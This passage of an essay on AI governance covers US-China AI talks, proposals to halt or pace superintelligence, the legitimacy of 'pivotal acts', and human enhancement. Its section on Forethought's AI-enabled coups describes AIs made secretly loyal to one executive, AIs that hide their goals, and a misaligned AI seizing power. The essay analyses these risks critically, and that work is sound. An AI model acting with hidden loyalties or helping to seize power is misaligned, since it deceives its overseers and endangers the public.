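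His government is nevertheless talking to China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September to meet by November for what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

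According to Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to Chinese state media, Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. VOA notes that neither government put the military agreement into a written statement after the talks. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

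MIRI's staged version of its plan begins with this kind of confidence-building, so the talks could be a first step. But they don't limit anyone's training runs, and an oral promise gives neither side anything to inspect. Each government could also want a hotline for its own safety while continuing to race.

Recent talks on a narrower subject went badly. On 21 November, a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord about weapons that select and attack targets without human control. States had already been discussing these weapons for more than a decade. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, although most countries supported work towards a treaty. A weapon endangers only its targets, while a misaligned superintelligence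 would also endanger its builders. States may therefore find superintelligence easier to give up, provided their leaders believe that it would endanger them too.

A few members of Congress want to go further than MIRI, which would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In a Senate speech on 2 December, he called AI a national emergency and demanded a pause in advanced AI development (Mint, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor*).

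The companies mostly want to slow down without stopping. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states mustn't build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop.

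Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a strong argument against a pause by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that binds China and lets inspectors verify compliance. The main disagreement is over whether anyone can build superintelligence safely soon. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts it is possible without arguing for it, and has to assume that good management and moderate caution will be enough. Whether a halt is feasible also depends partly on people like Amodei, since governments are less likely to attempt one while the heads of the leading companies tell them it can't work.

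Some of his proposals for American law, listed in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), would still help to build an off switch. They would let the authorities block the training, internal use or release of models that are too dangerous or don't meet the required safety standards. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait. On its own, that rule would only slow development, since it would still permit four to six new generations a year. Its main benefit is to give people time to study each model before it helps to build its successor.

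Anthropic has begun to apply weaker versions itself. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and it is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or can see when training starts. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already told investors about a delay in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The objection shows why MIRI's draft needs inspectors. If outsiders can't confirm that one American company has waited six weeks, China has no reason to trust a promise that all American companies have stopped.

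OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman answered Amodei within hours. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. A limit on ability would be closer to what people fear than a limit on computing, and better algorithms wouldn't loosen it. But a developer would have to know how capable a model was going to be before finishing its training. Nobody can yet predict that reliably, so Scher and colleagues settled for counting operations.

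## By what right could a few decide for everyone?

Governments that agree on a halt can at least claim to speak for their citizens. A company that used its AI to shut down every rival couldn't claim that, and neither could a secret government project that shut down its rivals in the rest of the world. The charge of transhumanist technocracy is that a small technical elite would set the terms of humanity's future by force, and justify this with its own forecast of disaster and its own idea of a good outcome.

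The charge contains four separate objections:

- The people whose lives the act would change haven't consented to it.
- Experts would make the decision, and nobody else could check their reasoning or remove them.
- To stop everyone from building dangerous AI, somebody has to watch people and coerce those who refuse.
- Whoever can stop everyone else may never have to give that power back.

A plan can be open to one of these objections without the others. An elected government that bombed a foreign data centre would answer to its own voters, but the people it bombed would not have consented. A treaty that every country signed would have the consent of governments, at least, but might still need a great deal of surveillance.

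The charge of transhumanist technocracy fits Yudkowsky's 2017 standards for an AGI project fairly well. The standards defined a good future in transhumanist terms and would have given the project's operators a veto over uploading and intelligence enhancement. But Yudkowsky also wanted the operators to hold back until something like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could take everyone's wishes into account. MIRI now wants governments to act instead.

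### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund's reply to anyone who wants to rule because they know best is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones to make, but he denies that this gives them authority over anyone. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

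Estlund defended this view against the economist Bryan Caplan in an online debate about giving economists more political power. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks what would follow if whoever knows best were allowed to make and enforce the laws. Catholics would have a right to rule if Catholicism were true, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was. Estlund says the argument is no better when it is made for economists. His objection also applies to alignment researchers.

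Estlund thinks a claim to expertise can justify authority only if it is acceptable to people with a wide range of views, excluding those who are crazy or vicious. He doubts that any group's claim to know more than others about politics would meet this standard, partly because experts may share some trait that narrows their moral vision. People can reasonably suspect this even if nobody has identified the trait.

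A group planning a pivotal act would rely on a forecast, that AI will kill everyone unless somebody acts, and on its own idea of a good future. The forecast doesn't pass Estlund's test today, since well-informed people such as Amodei reject it. A weaker forecast, that the risk is serious enough to justify precautions, might pass. The group's idea of a good future is much less likely to pass, because people can reject transhumanism without being crazy or vicious. Estlund's test therefore favours acts that only stop dangerous AI and leave the rest of the future open.

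Caplan objected that a majority bosses people too. Estlund answered in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that he had meant his question seriously and that it sometimes has a good answer, though "because I know best" isn't one. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that knowing best seems a much better reason than "because there are more of us". Other critics argue that reasonable people also object to democracy, so Estlund's test would rule out every form of government.

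This is a serious problem for Estlund's theory, but it doesn't help the experts much, because a practical objection remains that doesn't depend on his test. In *Authority and Expertise* (2016), Daniel Viehoff argues that following an expert is worthwhile only if it is easier than judging the matter yourself. Citizens often can't tell who the experts are, and those who can may have reason to follow different ones, so no expert has general authority over them all. Yudkowsky's view makes this worse, since he thinks people who lack the right mindset for alignment can't recognise it in others. If that is true, the public has no way to know which group to trust.

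Supporters of a pivotal act could answer that they want to rescue people, not rule them. A stranger who pulls you out of the path of a lorry has no authority over you and hasn't asked for your consent, but you probably wouldn't object. The comparison would work for an act that ended the danger in one step and required no further control over anyone, but nobody has described such an act in public. Anyone who destroyed the world's AI chips would then have to spend years stopping people from making new ones, which is much closer to governing than to rescuing.

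### Bensinger's defence

In 2022, when Mitchell Porter described the staged plan as taking over the world, Rob Bensinger answered that the phrase was misleading. It makes people think of conquerors, and he argued that no conqueror has ever been in the situation he had in mind. He gave three differences:

- If nobody carries out the act, everyone dies and the future loses all its value.
- Compared with that, it matters little who acts, because the universe has far more than enough resources for everyone.
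- The actor's own values needn't count for more than anyone else's in the long run, because it has adopted a plan, such as CEV, that is meant to prevent this.

The claim that everyone would otherwise die carries most of the weight. Let *p* be the chance of this if nobody acts, and *k* the chance that the actor keeps its promises afterwards. Count a good future as 1, extinction as 0, and a world whose rulers abuse their power as *b*. If the act itself works, and a world that survives without it has a good future, acting is better when

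*k* + (1 − *k*) × *b* > 1 − *p*.

The table shows how likely the actor must be to keep its promises. In the last column, abuse is as far below extinction in value as a good future is above it (*b* = −1).

| Chance that everyone dies if nobody acts | Trust needed if abuse is as bad as extinction | Trust needed if abuse is much worse than extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | More than 10% | More than 55% |
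| 50% | More than 50% | More than 75% |
| 10% | More than 90% | More than 95% |

Someone who is nearly certain of disaster can therefore accept an actor they hardly trust, while someone who puts the risk at 10% should demand an actor more trustworthy than almost any institution in history. Scher and colleagues think a 10% risk is enough to justify a treaty, but it doesn't follow that it would also justify letting one laboratory act for everyone.

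Bensinger's claim that it matters little who acts is harder to accept. People want power for reasons other than resources, such as status, revenge or religion, and a ruler with a whole galaxy's resources could still want to control how others live. Yudkowsky himself feared what the probable leaders of a global project would do with an aligned AGI, so he evidently thinks the choice of actor matters a lot. The claim is more plausible if it covers only actors who would keep their promises, but it then assumes that whoever acts would keep them, which critics doubt.

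He does have a substantial answer about consent, which is that the operators could spend a long time debating with the rest of the world whether CEV is a good idea and which version to use, and try to reach some consensus before going further. This would give people a say in the long-run future but not in the act itself, and they would be negotiating with someone who could overpower them all. After a successful act, no one outside could make the operators hold the debate or accept its result. Bensinger told Porter that he was equally pessimistic about any group inclined to abuse such a position, but he didn't say how the world would recognise such a group beforehand.

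So he rebuts the phrase "taking over the world" more successfully than the charge behind it. He shows that acting without consent could be better than the alternative, but not that any particular group is entitled to make that judgment.

### Who declares the emergency?

Many constitutions give governments extra powers in an emergency. In an early version, when the Roman Republic was in danger, a consul could name a dictator, usually at the Senate's request, to deal with a particular problem for at most six months. The dictator didn't declare the emergency himself. The arrangement lasted for centuries, but it failed against men who had armies of their own, such as Julius Caesar, who became dictator for life in 44 BC.

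A group that carried out a pivotal act in secret would have to decide for itself whether there was an emergency. Suppose developers are alarmed on 200 occasions, and the danger is real on 20 of them. A developer that judges for itself recognises all 20 real emergencies but also declares an emergency on 54 of the other 180 occasions, so only 27% of its declarations are right. An independent panel confirms 18 of the real emergencies and only nine false ones, so 67% of its confirmations are right. But it misses two real emergencies, either of which might have ended the world. The more of the alarms someone thinks are real, the more they will care about those two misses compared with the developer's 54 false declarations.

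The numbers are invented, but they show why the two sides disagree about more than democracy. An outside check is slower, will sometimes be wrong and could reveal the plan to rivals. It would be better for a legislature or several governments to agree publicly, before any crisis, on what evidence would count and who would examine it. That would remove much of the secrecy that the most dramatic pivotal acts depend on.

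Limits on the powers might be easier to design, since a task AGI is supposed to do one job. Its builders could require several people from different institutions to approve every new task. This would help only if none of them could change the AI alone and the AI couldn't persuade them all.

The hardest part is ending the powers. A Roman dictator was usually appointed to deal with a war or a riot, and everyone could see when it was over. After a pivotal act, somebody would have to keep others from building dangerous AI at least until people knew how to build advanced AI safely. Only specialists could judge when that point had come, and they might be the ones in charge. A fixed end date would remove the protection whether or not the alignment problem had been solved. The powers could instead expire unless outsiders renewed them, but this would work only if the operators couldn't ignore a refusal.

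An international halt does better on all three counts, at least in principle. Governments would declare the emergency in public, a treaty would list what inspectors may do, and members could withdraw. A pivotal act that ended the danger in days would have to omit most of these safeguards, so the case for it as an emergency measure is strong only if slower measures have already failed or clearly can't work in time.

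### What it takes to stop everyone

The objection to coercion applies to many technologies besides AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is a way for anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

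The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing highly illegal things, and states have no reliable way to solve the most serious problems between them. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

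Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. If it is true, a general remedy needs extremely effective policing, strong global governance, or both. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. If this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output.

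He expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction. Among eight billion people, that is at least 8,000, so the policy could imprison 800,000 innocent people. With some black balls, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else.

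Bostrom doesn't recommend all this, and he gives no verdict on whether the benefits are greater than the disadvantages. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages until the end, where he lists several. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority enforce its views. A world government could fall to a bad ideology and never allow anyone to try an alternative.

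For now, a halt would need much less surveillance than this, because officials would watch data centres and AI researchers rather than whole populations. But if better algorithms eventually made ordinary computers dangerous, monitoring their owners might involve something like Bostrom's tags. A halt is therefore easiest to reconcile with a free society if it is short, or if it also slows research into better algorithms.

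Surveillance may not even make people safer. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) expects it to increase risk by default. He has proposed looking for provably beneficial forms of surveillance but calls this speculative.

### Power that nobody can take back

A project that could prevent anyone else from building AGI would be close to a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligence, and it could leave people free to live in many different ways.

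A good singleton could end arms races and stop one state from using a new technology against the rest, but a bad one would be hard to correct. When a country adopts a ruinous policy, others overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and its reformers can point to places where life is better. A singleton has none of these checks, although a good one might deliberately keep different societies inside it. Bostrom thinks a singleton could also be permanently stable if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge.

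The ability to replace a bad government matters more than it may seem. Suppose a decent government has a 1% chance each year of turning bad, and people have a 5% chance each year of replacing a bad one. In the long run, the government is bad for

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17%

of the time. If nobody can replace it, the chance that it has turned bad within *t* years is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which is about 10% after ten years and 63% after a hundred. A singleton might be better protected against turning bad than an ordinary government. But unless that chance is almost zero, a long stable period without outside checks is dangerous, even though the purpose of the period is to give people as much time as they need.

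In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought study how a small group could get into such a position. They start from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going. If AI can replace all of them, a ruler no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

Forethought describes three ways in which this could make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

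A head of state could openly insist that military robots be loyal to him. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Some of the robots then obey an illegal order.

A chief executive could replace staff with obedient AIs and tell those AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next, until some of the AIs controlled weapons. Researchers have already built AIs that hide their real goals until they can act on them.

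A few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into an army's robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

Solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because an AI can be perfectly aligned with one person. The leaders of a coup in the country with the most advanced AI might eventually gain control of the world, and they could use AI to pursue their goals indefinitely.

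Forethought wants developers to train AIs to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, to search their models for secret loyalties, and to share advanced capabilities with several independent groups. It also wants their security to be strong enough to stop their own executives. It wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid concentrating AI development in one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but thinks some would be hard for a leader to remove alone. It also thinks leaders who never see an opportunity for a coup may never consider one.

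Several of these safeguards are incompatible with a pivotal act by a company. The act needs a small group with exclusive access to a very capable AI that does what its operators ask. Yudkowsky's demand for secrecy conflicts with sharing capabilities, and an AI trained to follow the law would refuse to destroy other people's chips. A developer could make an exception for its own emergency plan, but its AI would then help overpower the world if the right people asked. The exception for reducing other risks could allow a centralised project, but Forethought would still want it protected against coups.

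An attempted coup could also end with a misaligned AI taking power for itself. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to control it. A group that uses an AI to disable its rivals faces the same risk, however good its intentions.

### Lewis's conditioners

People worried about permanent power over the future long before AI. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis argued that every gain in humanity's power over nature is a gain in some people's power over others. He imagined a future age in which people learned to shape human nature through eugenics and scientific education. A few people in that age could then decide the values of everyone born afterwards, which would mean "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

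Lewis calls these people the conditioners. He thinks parents and teachers have always tried to pass on values, but they believed the same moral law, which he calls the Tao, bound both them and the children. He compares them to old birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners no longer believe in such a law, so they treat people as a poultry-keeper treats birds, for purposes the birds know nothing about.

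In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith sees a close resemblance between the book's conditioners and the programmers in Yudkowsky's account of CEV, who could set the values that guide the future without believing in an objective moral law. A democratic process wouldn't fully remove the resemblance, because even if one generation settled the long-run future by a worldwide vote, the voters would be a tiny minority of everyone the decision affected.

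But Carlsmith rejects Lewis's conclusion that anyone who shapes the future's values without the Tao is a tyrant. He imagines choosing whether to create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. Creating Bob doesn't enslave him, because he still thinks and chooses for himself, and he is glad to exist. Breaking into Alice's house and changing her brain would be different, because she already exists and doesn't want the change. Carlsmith thinks Lewis confuses deciding who will exist with overriding someone's will.

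Carlsmith also objects that Lewis tries to frighten readers into believing in an objective moral law instead of showing that there is one. If there is no such law, pretending otherwise wouldn't free anybody, and rulers who wrongly believed they were legitimate would be harder to correct. *The Invention of Man* (2008), another reply to Lewis, still treats some of his questions as profound, including whether people who redesign their minds would be freer or more enslaved.

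Carlsmith's distinction answers part of the charge against transhumanists, since influencing what kinds of people come to exist isn't tyranny in itself. It doesn't excuse a pivotal act, which would be done to billions of people who already exist and have wills of their own. Preservationists face Lewis's question too, because a generation that permanently banned enhancement would also be deciding what everyone born later may become.

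### Is there an ideology behind it?

Some critics think the problem lies in the movements that produced these plans. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru group them under the acronym TESCREAL (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism). Extropians and cosmists hope for space settlement and many kinds of posthuman minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

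Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics. Torres also argues that it encourages people to sacrifice those now alive for an imagined paradise, and asks what actions could be ruled out if the end is paradise and justifies the means. Pivotal acts face a very similar objection, that almost any amount of coercion can seem worthwhile if it secures a future with trillions of happy people.

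In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan grants that the TESCREAL concept has some use. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. An outsider may notice these shared assumptions more easily than they do, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on.

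Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also finds little evidence that these movements act on their strangest thought experiments. Most of Torres's complaints are about things every social movement does, such as raising money and advising governments. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, while criticising Yudkowsky for accepting military strikes to enforce a treaty. Brennan doesn't see how anyone could enforce the moratorium without threatening force.

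Brennan is right about the moratorium, and anyone who wants to stop AI worldwide has to say what happens to those who refuse. The defence of these movements' conduct is less relevant to pivotal acts. It shows that their members mostly behave like other campaigners, but Yudkowsky wrote that every pivotal use of AGI he knew of was far outside accepted politics. A person also doesn't need to be a longtermist to find such an act tempting, since saving the eight billion people now alive would be reason enough.

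Nielsen makes a more modest criticism that is harder to dismiss. Differential technological development is Bostrom's term for the idea that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Nielsen points out that this idea favours technocrats over everyone else, because it assumes that the cure for technology is more technology and so moves power towards those who build it. He thinks people who want to accelerate AI and people who fear it share a sense of agency over technology, while many others have little and experience technology as "something done to them". A pivotal act would be an extreme case of technology being imposed on people, even if it saved their lives.

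Stephen Casper, who works on AI safety, thinks the emphasis on alignment also suits AI companies. If the main danger is a misaligned AI, the solution is for them to build an aligned one, which could earn them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions. He expects advanced AI to spread as earlier technologies did, and points out that no country used nuclear weapons to take over the world in the 1940s. He therefore sees safety as a permanent struggle to build institutions rather than a problem to solve before a decisive moment.

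Steven Byrnes replied that most people who work on alignment know that alignment alone isn't enough, and that without it more and more people would eventually be able to build AIs that don't care whether humans live. Another commenter expected a decisive period of a few decades at most, after which much more intelligent beings would have outgrown today's political problems. Casper answered that people can easily use this view to justify harmful acts. Both sides have a point. Good institutions can't control an AI that nobody knows how to align, but the belief that politics will soon be obsolete is convenient for people who want to act without permission.

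Transhumanism doesn't require rule by experts. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the sociologist James Hughes argued for a democratic transhumanism. He wanted people to be free to enhance their own bodies and minds, and he wanted democratic governments to make sure the technologies are safe and available to everyone, not only the rich. He opposed both libertarians who would leave enhancement to the market and people who would ban it.

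Hughes's democratic transhumanism answers the objections about consent and accountability much better than a pivotal act does, but its supporters have to be willing to lose the vote. If most people wanted to ban enhancement, Hughes could try to persuade them or appeal to individual rights, but he couldn't use an AI to overrule them. Democratic politics is also slow, and no national electorate can consent on behalf of other countries. His programme is therefore more useful for deciding what to do in a stable period than for creating one.

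## What would transhumanists do with the time gained?

During a stable period, Hughes would let voters decide how people may change themselves. The transhumanists at MIRI have a more definite plan, which is to make some people much smarter, leave alignment to them, and build superintelligence only when it is safe. They want a halt because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it soon, but they would regard never building it as a tragedy.

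In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky described transhumanism as ordinary humanism without special exceptions. Most people agree it is good to pull a six-year-old off a railway line, and he sees no age at which saving a life turns from good to bad. Most people would also protect a boy from lead poisoning that would lower his IQ from 120 to 110. Yudkowsky thinks raising the IQ of the boy's sister from 110 to 120 would be just as good, provided there were no side effects. He sets no upper limit on lifespan or intelligence, and would welcome a million-year life if physics allows one.

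Someone who believes this has a lot to lose from a permanent ban, because people might go on dying of old age when they needn't. But they would lose even more from extinction, so they can want superintelligence and still ask everyone to stop building it for now.

### Safety before speed

The best-known argument for this order of priorities is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with what seems to be a case for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could support 10²³. Every second of delay in settling it therefore loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds can run on computers, Bostrom thinks the loss is vastly greater.

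Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should nevertheless care about safety far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might delay expansion by years or decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total. A one-percentage-point risk of extinction loses as much on average, so he would accept a delay of over ten million years to remove it. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, notes that many writers now use the phrase for what humanity would lose by never expanding, though Bostrom meant what it would lose through delay.

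The same arithmetic is also a reason to oppose some halts. If a halt had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, and so of preventing humanity from ever expanding, the expected loss would be as large as that from ten million years of delay. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument should therefore support a halt only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than it raises the risk of permanent stagnation.

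The argument also assumes that creating happy people is a good comparable to helping people who already exist. Bostrom recognised that many people reject this. He wrote that if only existing people matter, one has to balance the risk that they die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age while waiting.

### Smarter people before smarter machines

Soares and Yudkowsky would have people become smart enough to take on alignment, and MIRI's 2024 strategy update gives uploading as one example of how. They make a similar proposal in their 2025 book. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they want a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with help from a team of genetically engineered geniuses.

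Soares also has a political reason for this order. He thinks officials could tell fairly easily whether enhancement had worked, but would find it hard to tell when it had become safe to resume AI development, and that enhancement would carry much lower risks. This helps with the first stage but not the last, because officials of ordinary intelligence would still have to decide whether to believe the enhanced researchers when they said they had solved alignment.

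One route is genetic. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can choose among their embryos, and by 2025 several American companies were selling them predictions of the embryos' intelligence. The likely gain is small. Suppose that a DNA test explains a share *R*² of the differences in IQ between people. Siblings vary about half as much in their scores as strangers do, and the best of ten embryos will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in IQ points is then

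1.54 × 15 × √(*R*²/2).

This comes to about 4 points if the test explains 5% of the differences and about 5 if it explains 10%. A test that explained 50%, far more than present tests do, would give about 12. Even 12 points wouldn't make anyone smarter than today's smartest people. But if a whole generation gained that much, people with an IQ above 145 would become about ten times as common.

Larger gains would need methods that don't yet work in people. Researchers might grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's cells and repeat the selection over several generations in the lab. They might instead edit many genes at once, but each gene has a tiny effect on intelligence, and scientists often don't know which variants cause the effect. Many countries also ban editing embryos that will become children. With any method, the children would need 20 to 25 years to grow up and learn the field.

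Brain–computer interfaces wouldn't require waiting for a new generation to grow up. Implants already let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech by thinking. But these devices restore abilities that other people have, and nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person better at mathematics. A faster connection to a computer may not help alignment researchers much, since they are short of ideas. Nobody knows how to build an interface that improves reasoning, so it isn't possible to give a sensible date for one.

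Whole-brain emulation, or uploading, could deliver the most, because people could run the copies fast and make as many as they had computers for. Progress towards it is also easier to measure than progress towards AGI. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons, and in 2024 researchers published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000, so the number of neurons mapped doubled roughly every four years. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, and at that pace its diagram would take another eighty years. In 2025, another project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about 0.2% of the whole.

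Two mapped brains are too few to establish a trend, and AI has already made it much quicker to trace neurons in images. A halt that allowed specialised AI for neuroscience might therefore shorten the wait considerably. But a working copy of a brain takes more than a wiring diagram. Researchers have had the worm's diagram for decades and still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

If the first emulations were conscious, imperfect ones might suffer, and operators could pause, duplicate or delete any of them. Emulations might also become dangerous as they grew more powerful. Some supporters would upload many different people and enhance them slowly, so that none got far ahead of the others. That would be safer than enhancing one person, but it would take longer.

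None of these routes looks likely to produce much smarter researchers within ten years, so the programme needs either a halt of several decades or a breakthrough in emulation. If the halt is likely to be short, work on emulation would have to start before it, since training researchers for a new field could take up much of the halt.

### The long reflection

Smarter people might learn how to make an AI pursue any goal and still not know which goal to give it. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity first spend a long time thinking about this. In a passage in *peterbarnett's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill describes the "long reflection" as a stable state in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the best society would be. He now treats it as one version of "viatopia", his term for a position from which humanity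 could find its way to an excellent future. He compares aiming for viatopia to climbing to higher ground to look around when lost in the wilderness.

The main reason to reflect is that every past generation has made moral mistakes it didn't notice. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that people settling space a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and that today they might take factory farming. A subtler error could also lose almost all the possible value without anyone meaning harm. For example, pleasure might be all that matters, and humanity might fill the galaxy with beings whose desires are satisfied but who feel very little pleasure.

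Supporters of the long reflection disagree about how long it should last. The economist Robin Hanson, in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), cites estimates including "centuries (or more)" from Ord, thousands or millions of years from Wei Dai, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. At first, nobody had worked out the idea in much detail. *Quotes about the long reflection* reports finding very few public sources on it by the time Ord's book *The Precipice* came out in 2020.

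Bensinger thinks fast emulations could finish the reflection in a few calendar years. At 10,000 times normal speed, the rate in Yudkowsky's upload example, 300 years of debate would take 11 days and 30,000 years would take three years, but a million years would still take a century. Only the emulations would have taken part in the debate. Everyone else would have to trust the conclusions of people who had spent thousands of years growing apart from them, slow the emulations down to have the conclusions explained, or become emulations too.

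Hanson objects to the control that a long reflection would need. Somebody would have to prevent large, irreversible changes everywhere to keep the future open, and he sees a real possibility that such a regime would never end. He also argues that preventing change for so long would alter people's attitudes and values. A reply in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* describes the reflection as rather dystopian-sounding but preferable to the alternatives, which include destruction by AGI and economic pressure that gradually changes what emulated minds care about.

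Hanson is persuasive about the longest versions of the reflection, since no human institution has lasted even ten thousand years. A shorter reflection that restricted only a few decisions, such as launching a sovereign AI or settling other stars, would need much less control. But a movement like China's Cultural Revolution might still take over partway through, when people already knew how to build superintelligence and were holding back only by choice.

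### What a year of waiting costs

Delaying superintelligence to gain this time would harm people now alive. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so for each year of delay, people now alive would collectively lose about 0.8% of whatever they would have gained from superintelligence. The percentage is the same whether they would have gained fifty extra years of life or a thousand.

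A lower risk of catastrophe can repay this cost. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers launch it now, and *q* the chance if they launch it after *t* years. Suppose that a successful launch would give people so much that the ordinary years before it hardly matter. Waiting is then better for people now alive when

0.992ᵗ × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

| Risk if launched now | Risk must fall below this after 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
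|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 2.5% | No fall is enough |
| 20% | 19.4% | 13.3% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 45.8% | 41.3% |

If the risk is 20% today, a ten-year halt is worth the wait if it cuts the risk to 10%, but not if it cuts it only to 15%. The figures for longer delays slightly overstate the case for waiting, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

People also differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, so if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, lowering it by less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough to make a year's wait worthwhile for them. Someone very old, with a 15% chance of dying within the year, would need the risk to fall by about 14 points. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who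 are young and comfortable, though an old person might prefer some delay for the sake of their grandchildren.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

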